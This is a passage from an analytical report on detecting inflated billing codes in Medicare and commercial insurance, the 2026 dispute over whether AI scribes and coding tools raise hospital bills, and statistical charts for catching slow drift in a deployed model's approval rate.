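| Low | 3.3 days | 3.0 days |
| All stays | 5.1 days | 4.9 days |

Relabeling would produce this pattern. Suppose a hospital moves a patient who stays 5.5 days from the medium level to the high one. That stay is shorter than the high-level average and longer than the medium-level average, so both averages fall, although nobody has gone home earlier and the average for all stays has not changed.

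But two real trends together could produce the same pattern. If hospitals treated every kind of patient faster while also admitting sicker patients, the average stay would fall at each level but remain about the same overall. The HHS Office of Inspector General rejected greater efficiency as an explanation because the overall average barely moved, but that does not rule out this combination.

In Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024), a representative of the American Hospital Association offers a different explanation, pointing out that simpler care has increasingly moved out of hospitals. That can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if all the lost stays had been below the highest level, that level's share would have grown from 32% to about 34%, but it grew to 40%. Losing simple cases also cannot increase the number of severe ones.

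The report lists two further warning signs. In 54% of the highest-level stays, the level depended on a single diagnosis, and Medicare paid about $10 billion more for these stays than it would have without those diagnoses. Almost 30% of the highest-level stays were more than a fifth shorter than the typical stay in their group. This second figure is weaker evidence of upcoding than it looks. If the logarithm of the length of stay follows a bell curve, and about two-thirds of stays last between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical length, then about a third of stays would count as short even without upcoding. A rise in the share of short stays over time would be stronger evidence.

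The inspector general's staff worked only from bills and acknowledged that they would need medical records to judge individual stays. They recommended that Medicare review the suspicious stays. Medicare declined, saying that more work was needed to determine which changes in billing came from upcoding. The recommended review would have been one way to do that work.

### How much of the growth the patients explain

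Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, tried to predict how many severe cases there should have been. They used almost 38 million hospital stays in five states, covering patients with private insurance as well as Medicare. For each of 239 base groups, they used the 2011 stays to fit a formula that predicted the chance of a top-level code from the hospital and the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, existing conditions and length of stay. They then applied these formulas to later patients. An insurer does the same when it estimates how often its launch model would have approved this year's claims.

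Top-level stays rose 41% between 2011 and 2019, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The formula predicted a rise of 13%, to 19.4. Changes in patients and hospitals therefore explained about a third of the growth. The unexplained growth corresponded to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, of which Medicare paid $4.6 billion.

Crespin and colleagues call the unexplained two-thirds an upper bound on the increase in upcoding, because patients may have become sicker in ways that discharge records do not show. But other features of the design push the estimate down. The researchers measured existing conditions using the diagnoses that hospitals record, and this measure rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by 19% between 2016 and 2019. If some of that rise came from changed coding, the adjustment counted it as real illness. A new diagnosis coding system also forced the researchers to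 restart their baseline in 2016, so they assumed that upcoding did not grow between 2015 and 2016. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the unexplained growth, but changed coding could account for more than that.

Medicare billing records show that favorable codes became more common, but they are much less informative about whether fraud was the cause. One code for a specific type of heart failure appeared on 2.7% of heart failure stays in 2016 and on 20.6% in 2019. Patients' health cannot have changed that fast, but official guidance issued for 2017 had explained how to specify the type, so hospitals may have become more precise. The share of hospitals with certified electronic records also grew from 28% to 96% over the study period, which made it easier to record both real and doubtful complications.

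### Private plans and whole counties

More than half of eligible Medicare patients now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private plans receive a monthly payment for each member. To set that payment, Medicare multiplies a base amount by the member's risk score, which rises with each serious diagnosis the plan reports. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. In 2022 a plan would have received $8,010 a year for him, or $11,630 if it also reported vascular disease. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have less reason to record every diagnosis.

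Different people choose private plans, so a gap in risk scores between the two groups could reflect differences in health as well as coding. Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, including both groups. When people move between traditional Medicare and private plans, the county's health stays the same, so its average score should change only if the two systems code the same people differently. Suppose the private share of a county rises from 20% to 40% and the county's average score rises by 1.2%. A fifth of the population has moved, so private coding must raise a person's score by about 6%.

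MedPAC reports that Geruso and Layton found roughly that effect in the first year after people joined a private plan, and a further 2% in the second. The estimate is valid only if the county's health doesn't change along with its enrollment. It is also an average, so it can't show which plans or diagnoses are responsible.

MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill on average in private plans and traditional Medicare. It attributes any remaining gap in risk scores to coding intensity. MedPAC estimates that private plan members' scores were 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects 10% for 2026. Medicare reduces private plan scores by 5.9% to compensate. After that reduction, the 2026 scores would still be about 4% too high, at a projected cost of $22 billion.

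The decline comes mainly from a new scoring formula, which removed or limited diagnoses that private plans had coded more aggressively. MedPAC scored the 2024 data both ways, much as Medicare had done with the hospital groups, and found coding intensity of about 18% under the old formula and 9% under the new one. Changing what a code is worth therefore did more than the uniform 5.9% cut and affected the highest-coding organizations most. The uniform cut also penalizes plans that code less aggressively, because plans with 16% of members had coding intensity below 5.9%.

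These projections can change substantially within a year. A year earlier, MedPAC projected coding intensity of 16% for 2025, but it now projects 12%. About half of the revision came from using actual scores under the new formula. Most of the rest came from a slower trend, since the gap in scores had been growing by 1.6 percentage points a year but grew by only 0.7 in the latest data. An insurer that projects a model's drift from a few early months could easily make a larger error.

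Medicare's leaders dispute the estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, cites an analysis in which Medicare officials put the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2%. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, from Becker's Payer Issues, also reports that Medicare's leaders released competing estimates in 2026.

Several outside studies are closer to MedPAC's estimate. Three 2025 studies that MedPAC cites used different methods and estimated coding intensity at 8.4% in 2014, and 17.4% and 18.6% in 2021, all before the new formula. Oseran and colleagues (2025) combined medical records with laboratory tests, whose results don't come from the plan or its coders, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans, though diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that plans reported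 obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. A large coding gap before 2024 is well supported, but its size in 2026 is still a projection. MedPAC says that the available data often cannot separate more complete records from fraudulent ones.

### How auditors choose and charge

Auditors can't recode every chart, so they use billing data to decide where to look. The simplest method is to compare each hospital with its peers. In the inspector general's data, most hospitals billed between 13% and 52% of their stays at the highest level, but the top 5% billed between 52% and 79%. A hospital that takes the region's most difficult cases may legitimately bill near the top, so a fair comparison has to account for differences in patients.

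Outlier reports use the comparison to issue routine warnings. Medicare's report for hospitals, called PEPPER, has flagged those at or above the 80th percentile on measures such as the share of stays with a single complication. Because the cutoff is a percentile, about one hospital in five is flagged on each measure, whether none or all of them are inflating their bills.

Anomaly scores combine several measures, so they can pick out a hospital that is moderately unusual in many ways. A basic version takes each measure's distance from the peer average in standard deviations, squares it and adds up the results. A hospital that is two standard deviations above average on each of three measures scores 12. If the measures were independent and followed bell curves, about 0.74% of ordinary hospitals would score at least that high by chance, or about 22 out of 3,000. In practice the measures are correlated,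 so analysts have to adjust for that.

Random audits recover less money per review than targeted ones, but auditors still need them to estimate the overall error rate.

To recover money from thousands of bills, an auditor reviews a random sample and extrapolates. Suppose a hospital submits 10,000 similar claims. The auditor reviews 100 and finds an average overpayment of $300, with a standard deviation of $900. The best estimate of the total is $3 million, but the standard error of the average is 900 / √100 = $90. Medicare's contractors usually demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval:

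10,000 × ($300 − 1.28 × $90) = about $1.85 million

If the sample is random and large enough for the formula to work, the demand will exceed the true overpayment only about 10% of the time. Uncertainty in the estimate lowers the amount the auditor demands. With 400 reviews and the same average, the demand would rise to about $2.42 million.

In 2020, the inspector general's staff audited claims for severe malnutrition, a diagnosis that can raise a stay to the highest level. Of the 200 claims they reviewed, 164 had led to the wrong payment. They extrapolated from this sample to estimate $1 billion in overpayments over two years.

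An insurer could use the lower limit to claim compensation from a vendor whose model had drifted, since this limit protects the vendor from an excessive demand. But the lower limit usually underestimates the damage, so the insurer should use the upper limit, about $4.15 million in the first example, to decide whether the model is safe to keep using.

### What audits recover, deter and get wrong

Direct review of bills catches only a small part of the rise in codes. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate by Joiner and colleagues that Medicare's random reviews detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent hospital upcoding between 2010 and 2019. They infer that fraud makes up a minority of upcoding in the broad sense. That is plausible, but a reviewer who checks a bill against the chart will accept a doubtful diagnosis if the chart supports it, so the true amount of fraud could be higher.

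Deterrence may matter more. Silverman and Skinner found that use of the expensive pneumonia code dropped significantly after 1996, which they attribute to lawsuits and bad publicity. Lawsuits don't change how sick patients are, so the drop also suggests that part of the earlier rise was inflated. But hospitals may also have become afraid to use the code for patients who qualified for it.

Maggie Shi's 2024 study *Monitoring for Waste* compared hospitals near the borders between regions with more and less aggressive Medicare auditors. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from changes in hospitals' later behavior rather than from repayment of old bills. Shi found no evidence of harm to patients, although hospitals' administrative costs rose. The audits targeted unnecessary hospital stays, so the result may not carry over to inflated codes. In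 the inspector general's report, highest-level stays kept rising under Medicare's ordinary monitoring, which is another reason for caution.

False accusations are a serious risk of these methods, because inflated billing may be rare even among outliers. Suppose 60 of 3,000 hospitals inflate their bills, and an auditor flags the 150 with the highest codes. Even if those 150 include 36 of the 60, the other 114 are innocent. In 2013 New Mexico stopped Medicaid payments to 15 mental health and addiction providers after an outside audit pointed to possible fraud. The state's attorney general eventually cleared all 15, but several had already closed or handed over their patients.

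Audits can also go wrong by holding the current record to a stricter standard than the baseline. Medicare audits private plans by checking whether medical records support their diagnoses. But its payment formula comes from traditional Medicare's bills, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. Insurers argue that removing these errors only from the plans' records would underpay the plans. Medicare refused to adjust for this in a 2023 rule, which also let it extrapolate from audited samples to a plan's whole contract. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 on procedural grounds, without settling the statistical question.

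The same problem can arise with a model. If 5% of its approvals were wrong at launch and 5% are wrong now, an auditor who counts every current error as drift will report drift even though the error rate has not changed.

### Which designs a model's owner can use

Most of the Medicare designs need something besides the record of decisions, and the owner of a model may not have it.

| Design | What the owner needs | Who is likely to have it |
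|---|---|---|
| Independent recoding | Original case files from both periods | An insurer or hospital |
| Comparison by ownership | Records from organizations with different incentives | A regulator or a large vendor |
| Price change | A known change in what some decisions pay | A hospital, or an insurer that sees the bills |
| Two formulas | Old and new scoring rules, and the original inputs | Almost any owner |
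| Prediction from recorded features | Features that the model does not write | An insurer with good records |
| Whole markets | All cases in several regions, with different levels of use | A regulator, or an owner with a staggered rollout |

The price design is especially useful when someone suspects that money is driving the drift, because accidental drift would not be expected to follow the payment schedule. If the favorable codes rise most where the reward has just increased, the owner should look for a link to revenue, such as a vendor that tunes its tool to increase billing. A hospital that pays the same price for every decision cannot use this test.

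Geruso and Layton's design can also be applied to deployed models. Suppose an insurer's staff send the easier claims to a model and keep the harder ones. The model will approve a larger share of its claims than the staff do, even if it applies the same standard. But if the share of a region's claims that the model handles rises from 20% to 40%, and the region's total approval rate rises from 30% to 31%, the model's approval rate on the claims that moved is about 5 percentage points higher than the staff's would have been. Sending the model easier claims doesn't bias this estimate, provided that the region's claims and the staff's standards haven't changed.

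Peer comparison is easy to adopt, but it can fail completely when the peers drift too. A hospital that matched the national average in both 2014 and 2019 would have raised its share of stays billed at the highest level from 32% to 40% without becoming an outlier. Medicare Advantage has a similar problem because MedPAC compares private plans with traditional Medicare, where some doctors now also have a financial reason to record more diagnoses. If those doctors record more, the gap will narrow even if private plans do not change.

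Models make shared drift more likely. If a hundred hospitals rent the same coding tool, one update can shift the coding at all of them, and each will still look normal beside the others. An owner who compares a model's output with that of its peers should therefore also compare it with a baseline from a fixed date, or with output from organizations that use a different model.

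## The dispute over AI coding tools and rising hospital bills

Insurers now say AI tools are inflating hospital bills. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a network of 31 US health insurers, estimated that more complex billing had cost its companies an extra $942 million over two years (Niasse 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker and their records more complete. The bills alone cannot show who is right, which was also true of the earlier rise in Medicare codes.

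### What the tools do

An AI scribe drafts the doctor's note from the audio of a patient's visit. A coding tool searches notes, laboratory results and lists of known conditions for billable diagnoses. Advisory Board (2026) describes how scribes can raise payments. Fuller notes can justify a higher billing level, and many scribes suggest codes that the doctor might have left out. Doctors who spend less time on notes may also see more patients, which raises revenue even if coding stays the same.

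People usually check the tools' output. A doctor edits and signs the note, and a human coder often approves the final codes. Suppose a tool suggests anemia for 15% of patients every year. If coders accept two-thirds of those suggestions in the first year and nine-tenths in the second, the share of patients with the code rises from 10% to 13.5%, although the tool hasn't changed. A hospital that stores the suggestions alongside the final codes can tell whether the tool's suggestions or the coders' decisions changed, but an insurer sees only the final codes.

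### The insurers' figures

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analyzed Blue Cross claims for hospital stays by commercially insured patients between April 2022 and March 2025. The participating insurers covered about 62 million people. The researchers counted a stay as complex if its payment group indicated a complication, and left out conditions with only one payment level.

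They then compared the 10% of hospitals where complex stays had grown fastest with all the others. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the first group and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the second.

To find out whether care had changed too, the researchers looked at women giving birth. Anemia from sudden blood loss counts as a complication that can raise the payment, according to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which appears reliably in claims. This time the high-growth group was hospitals where the share of maternity stays with the anemia code had grown by at least 30%.

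| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, high-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, high-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

One Blue Cross insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where recorded diagnoses of this anemia had risen exceptionally fast, from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

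To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues compared spending in 2024–2025 with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. They estimate that coding accounts for about a fifth of the 9% rise in hospital spending per member between 2023 and 2024. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* puts the cost at about $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

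This method attributes any increase in complexity to coding, so it would also count patients who really were sicker. In the earlier study of five states by Crespin and colleagues, changes in patients and hospitals explained about a third of the growth in top-level stays. If the same share applied here, the $663 million would fall to about $440 million.

The September estimate compares hospital stays in 2024 and 2025 with a 2023 baseline. According to Niasse, secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of the $942 million. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, codes for partial blockages rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anemia diagnoses also increased, but transfusions did not.

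The total is less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people the companies cover. It measures spending above the 2023 level, not the amount that AI added. Luke Chalker, an executive at the association, acknowledged that several factors affect coding and said AI was "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

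### The hospitals' and vendors' case

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues that the population is aging, chronic disease is more common, and simpler care has moved out of hospitals, leaving them with sicker patients. It adds that coding rules have changed, that AI makes coding more accurate, and that hospitals are legally required to code properly.

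Some of these explanations fit the evidence better than others. The association notes that hospitals' case mix index rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But that index is calculated from the hospitals' own codes, so inflated coding would also raise it. The move to outpatient care could raise the share of stays that are complex, but it can't explain the anemia figures, because few births have moved out of hospitals. The best-known rule change, in 2021, affected how doctors bill for office visits rather than how hospitals bill for stays.

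Past under-recording is harder to dismiss. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief* that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that vendors also say records have been incomplete for years and that the tools can correct them.

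A randomized trial by Afshar and colleagues gives this argument some support. Sixty-six practitioners in two states began using an AI scribe at randomly assigned times over 24 weeks, and professional coders reviewed their diagnosis codes. The codes were significantly more accurate with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. This is good evidence that a scribe can improve coding in clinics, but it doesn't show whether tools that search hospital records for billable complications do the same. The American Hospital Association itself asked Medicare in March 2026 to encourage vendors to test coding tools for hallucinations, which are details that an AI model makes up.

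Accurate codes can still raise costs. The health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some make no difference to the patient's care. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and technology companies, warns that more intensive coding would increase spending even if every code were correct. An insurer may therefore have good reason to renegotiate its prices even without evidence of upcoding.

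Each side has money at stake. Insurers pay the bills, and some have begun cutting payments. Dai and colleagues report that since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many claims for high-level office visits by one level unless the records clearly support the higher level. Hospitals receive the extra payments, and vendors advertise them to sell coding tools. One vendor promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent.

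The two sides may disagree less in private than in public. According to Advisory Board, Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson institute, said investors, insurers and healthcare providers all privately agreed that AI scribes increase coding intensity. Their agreement doesn't settle whether the added codes are correct.

### Hospitals chosen because they grew

Any group of hospitals chosen for fast growth will show fast growth. If growth rates follow a bell curve, the top tenth will exceed the rest by about 1.95 standard deviations on average. The gap in the Blue Cross data was 8.8 percentage points, so ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 4.5 points would be enough to produce it.

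At small hospitals, chance variation between quarters is larger than that. The smallest hospitals in the analysis had 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter. The difference between two quarters of that size has a standard error of about 11 points.

But the complex share rose in almost every quarter, and chance is a poor explanation for such a steady rise. If these hospitals had just had an unusually low first quarter and an unusually high last one, the quarters in between would have been roughly flat.

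Yearly averages are more informative because the headline figures compare a spring quarter with a winter one, and complex stays are more common in winter.

| Twelve months to March | Complex share, fastest-growing tenth | Complex share, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| 2024 | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| 2025 | 57.4% | 53.6% |

The fastest-growing hospitals gained 4.6 points in one year and 4.1 in the next. This fits poorly with the insurers' explanation, because Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline from before significant AI adoption, and these hospitals' figures were already rising that fast by then. The hospitals may have adopted AI early. They may also have been running older programs to improve their records. *Payer study* (2026), by the healthcare finance managers' association HFMA, points out that many hospitals ran such programs before AI.

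The high-growth hospitals also started below the others, so their rise could reflect catching up as well as inflated coding. In early 2025 the other hospitals recorded anemia in 8.2% of maternity stays. Reaching that rate would account for 4.2 points of the high-growth group's 8.3-point rise, but the group rose another 4.1 points, well past the others. Hospitals that start low also meet the 30% rule more easily, since a rise from 4% to 5.2% qualifies but a rise from 7.9% to 10% does not. The other hospitals may also miss real cases, so their rate isn't necessarily the right one.

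### Anemia without transfusions

The comparison with transfusions tests whether a diagnosis comes with its usual treatment. An auditor can use this test without reading charts, as long as the treatment appears in the claims and doctors haven't changed when they use it.

The high-growth hospitals gave 20 transfusions for every 100 anemia codes in 2022 and about 10 in 2025. At the other hospitals, the rate fell only from 14 to 13. Anemia codes at the high-growth hospitals rose by 8.3 points and transfusions by 0.4, or about one extra transfusion for every 20 extra codes. This is strong evidence that the newly coded patients were, on average, less ill than those who had the code before.

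It is much weaker evidence that the diagnoses were false. Shawn Stack of HFMA notes that doctors often manage postpartum anemia with iron, medication or observation. National reporting rules also let a hospital list a secondary diagnosis that needed only evaluation or monitoring, so a real but mild case can be billable.

Transfusions also rose somewhat more than the insurers suggest. The increase from 0.8% to 1.2% is only 0.4 percentage points, but it is a 50% rise. If true anemia had grown in the same proportion, it would have gone from 4% to 6% of maternity stays, explaining about a quarter of the rise in codes.

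Laboratory results would be a better test. Doctors diagnose anemia partly from hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the laboratory measures it the same way no matter who writes the note. If the average hemoglobin of patients coded as anemic rose toward normal, the hospital would be applying the code to milder cases. If the share of all patients with low hemoglobin stayed the same, the patients would not have become sicker. An auditor would also need to check that the hospital hadn't started testing more people, because more tests find more anemia.

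The audit of the outlier system is the most direct evidence of false codes. In 2024, 23.5% of the system's maternity stays had an anemia code. If fewer than 20% of those codes were valid, at least 18.8% of stays had an unsupported one. Even if all the 2022 codes were also wrong, the share of stays with unsupported codes would have risen by at least 15.9 points. More complete recording of valid cases could then explain at most 4.7 points of the 20.6-point rise.

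That calculation assumes that the audited cases were representative of those coded in 2024 and the criteria were fair. The insurer's obstetrician took part in the review, and the published account doesn't give the criteria or the number of charts reviewed. The insurer also chose a hospital system that was one of the largest outliers in the country, so the result can't be extended to other hospitals. The result would support the case against AI only if that system's coders had been using an AI tool, and Wennberg and colleagues don't establish that they were.

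### Was it the AI?

The Blue Cross researchers mostly inferred AI use from timing, surveys and press releases. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reports that some hospitals "followed the same patterns we see in known AI adopters". Using those patterns to identify adopters would be circular, because rapid growth in complex codes would be treated as evidence of AI use and then explained by it. Digital Health Insights points out that the research does not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used.

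The association does cite one hospital that announced a switch to AI. The hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in its state. This is a better comparison, but a single hospital's rating could have risen for many other reasons.

Adoption also seems too widespread to explain growth at so few hospitals. Wennberg and colleagues cite a fall 2024 survey in which 45% of 43 nonprofit respondents were testing or using autonomous coding and 60% ambient scribes. If those rates are even roughly typical, most adopters were among the 90% of hospitals with slower growth. The tools may still matter, but a hospital's settings, staff and financial goals would then matter more than whether it had bought one.

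Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* began with hospitals that had publicly announced AI scribes. It covers outpatient visits at six large health systems, using claims from all types of insurer. Doctors bill these visits at up to five levels, and the table shows the share billed at levels 4 and 5.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
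|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The increases are large, but the study has no comparison group, and much of the period came before the systems widely used scribes. Midway through the period, the 2021 rule change also began basing the billing level on the difficulty of the doctor's decisions or the length of the visit, instead of on how much history and examination the note contained.

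Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 across US physician offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is rough, but the six systems' increases of 7 to 12 points by 2024, for levels 4 and 5 together, are not much larger. Most of the rise might therefore have happened without AI.

Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or unrelated health systems, and because AI follows coding rules more consistently than people do. Neither argument rules out inflated codes. Coding at hospitals that rent similar tools can drift in the same direction without a conspiracy, and a tool that applies the rules perfectly to an exaggerated note will still produce an exaggerated code. Hospitals and health systems are Trilliant's main customers, according to Healthcare Innovation's interview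 *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* In that interview, Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, acknowledged there is no hard evidence either way.

The best evidence that scribes themselves affect billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used each doctor's adoption date to compare 698 adopters with 867 nonadopters between January 2023 and April 2025. It subtracted the change among nonadopters from the change among adopters to remove any trend the groups shared. The two groups had shown similar trends before adoption.

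After adoption, doctors billed 5.8% more a week. The increase was 1.81 relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price doctors' services, and was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, a rise of 2.8%, according to UCSF. More visits therefore explain about half of the extra billing. The rest came from billing about 3% more per visit, which could reflect better records, more services or upcoding.

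Insurers did not refuse more of the adopters' claims, but this is weak evidence that the claims were accurate, because an insurer can pay an inflated claim without reading the note. Doctors chose whether and when to use a scribe, so the adopters may have differed in other ways. Holmgren and colleagues also adjusted for illnesses recorded over the previous year. If scribes had already added diagnoses to those records, the adjustment would hide part of the scribes' effect.

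Vendors' figures are much higher. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites a report on the scribe vendor Suki in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure. Another vendor claims $13,000 a year per clinician. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study with comparison clinicians, in which extra visits brought in only $167 a month per adopter. The controlled studies make a modest effect on office billing credible, but they did not examine hospital stays, which account for all of the $942 million.

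### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would start with the date each hospital department switched on each tool. Participants in the Peterson workshop suggested requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helps with coding, which could supply those dates. Some insurers at the workshop described an immediate jump in coding intensity when hospitals activated the tools. If hospitals adopt the tools at different times, average coding intensity can rise slowly even when each hospital's rises suddenly. Aligning the records by adoption date would reveal any such jumps.

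The study would also need comparison hospitals that adopted the tools later, ideally in random order. A rise caused by sicker patients or new coding rules should appear at both groups of hospitals at the same time, while a rise caused by the tools should appear at each hospital after it adopts them.

That would establish whether the tools raised coding rates, but not whether the new codes were right. To check accuracy, independent coders would have to review charts from before and after adoption at both groups of hospitals, without knowing the hospital, the date or the original codes. They should review patients with and without the anemia code, to count both false and missed cases.

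Suppose 80% of anemia codes are valid before adoption, and the tools reduce this to 70% while the comparison hospitals stay at 80%. A review would need about 540 coded charts from each hospital group in each period, or about 2,160 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if cases from the same hospital resemble one another. A large insurer or hospital chain could still afford a review of this size in a dispute over hundreds of millions of dollars.

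AI scribes make the review harder because they write part of the evidence. Trilliant and Dai et al. both suggest checking notes or codes against recordings of the visits. Hospitals normally wouldn't have recordings from before adoption, but they could record visits for a few weeks before letting doctors see the AI's drafts.

Hospitals could separate the effects of the scribe and the coding tool by introducing them several months apart. They could also run old charts through each new version of the coding tool to see whether the tool itself had changed.

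The researchers should count the codes that hospitals submit, because insurers' automatic cuts can make the paid codes look stable while the submitted ones keep rising. Those cuts may also change how hospitals code, so the comparison hospitals should bill the same insurers as the hospitals that adopted the AI tools.

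## How slow a drift can be and still be caught

Most change-detection theory assumes that the approval rate jumps once and then stays at its new level. In the running example, it instead climbs by 0.1 percentage points a week. Each week's evidence grows with the square of the gap from the baseline, so the early weeks add very little, and the last six weeks of an 18-week climb supply about 70% of the total. *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes* (2026) warns that a test designed for one abrupt change may have less power against a gradual one.

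The advantage of a ramp is that it keeps growing. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that when false alarms are very rare, the best possible delay is the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach the logarithm of the average run length. Suppose the rate rises by *δ* standard errors a week. After *T* weeks the evidence is about *δ*²*T*³/6, so with an average of *A* weeks between false alarms,

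*T* ≈ (6 × ln *A* / *δ*²)^(1/3)

Halving the slope of a ramp therefore multiplies the delay by only 1.6, while halving the size of a sudden jump multiplies it by about 4. In the running example, *δ* is 0.069, which is the weekly rise of 0.1 points divided by the weekly standard error of 1.45. With 33 years between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of 21 weeks.

### Delays on real charts

Ordinary charts do slightly better than that. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, compared several kinds of chart on steady ramps. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, and in companion pages on Shewhart charts and EWMA charts, reprints their results and those of later studies. Interpolating to the slope of the running example gives these approximate delays:

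| Weekly chart | Average wait for a false alarm | Weeks from start of drift to alarm | Extra approvals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 9 years | 25 | 325 |
| Shewhart with a rule for runs of high weeks | 9 years | 20 | 210 |
| CUSUM | 33 years | 18 | 170 |
| EWMA | 33 years | 17 | 150 |

The added rule raises an alarm when four weeks out of five are moderately far from the baseline on the same side. The CUSUM catches drift sooner than either Shewhart chart, even though it raises fewer false alarms. It has no advantage over a well-chosen EWMA, because the proofs that it is optimal apply only to sudden jumps.

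A more elaborate chart may not help the insurer catch drift faster. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, found no benefit from feeding the output of one chart into another or from smoothing an average twice, which at least one team has done to look for linear drift. Double smoothing can give older weeks more weight than the current one, which makes a recent change harder to catch. Published comparisons don't show this problem because the change in them is assumed to begin on the first day of monitoring. Charts that average everything since launch have the same weakness, as the running-average error rates did.

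Liang and colleagues' own method is a better-founded refinement. It tests each recent week as the possible start of the change, assuming the change has grown at a known rate since then. If the rate is unknown, it tests a range of rates, which was almost as fast in simulations.

The next table follows the same CUSUM as the drift gets slower.

| Rise per week | Weeks to alarm | Approval rate at alarm | Extra approvals by then |
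|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 18 | 31.8% | 170 |
| 0.05 points | 27 | 31.4% | 190 |
| 0.01 points | 79 | 30.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 points | 340 | 30.3% | 580 |

A drift a hundred times slower takes about 19 times as long to catch, but it does only about three and a half times as much damage before it is caught. Cutting the number of claims tenfold, from 1,000 a week to 100, only roughly doubles the time the CUSUM takes to catch the original drift, to about 37 weeks.

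Error in the baseline limits how slow a drift can be and still be caught, even though in theory no drift is too slow. The slowest drift in the table raises the alarm when the rate is 0.3 points above 30%, but a baseline estimated from 13 weeks of claims has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the insurer could not tell that drift from an error in its baseline.

### A fixed baseline or a rolling one

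The gap between the weekly approval rate and a fixed launch baseline grows every week. Suppose the insurer instead compares each week with the average of the previous 15, whose midpoint is eight weeks back. Once the drift has lasted 15 weeks, the gap stays at 0.8 points, about half a standard error, as long as the drift continues at the same pace. An alert set at three standard errors would take around 150 weeks to go off. By then the model would be approving about 45% of claims and would have approved some 11,000 extra.

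A CUSUM adds up a steady 0.8-point gap only if the gap is above the chart's break-even point. A chart tuned to a 1-point rise breaks even at 0.5 points and would eventually raise an alarm, while one tuned to a 3-point rise breaks even at 1.5 points and would do so only by chance. With this rolling baseline, even the more sensitive chart would catch a drift slower than about 0.06 points a week only by chance, a limit that a fixed baseline doesn't have.

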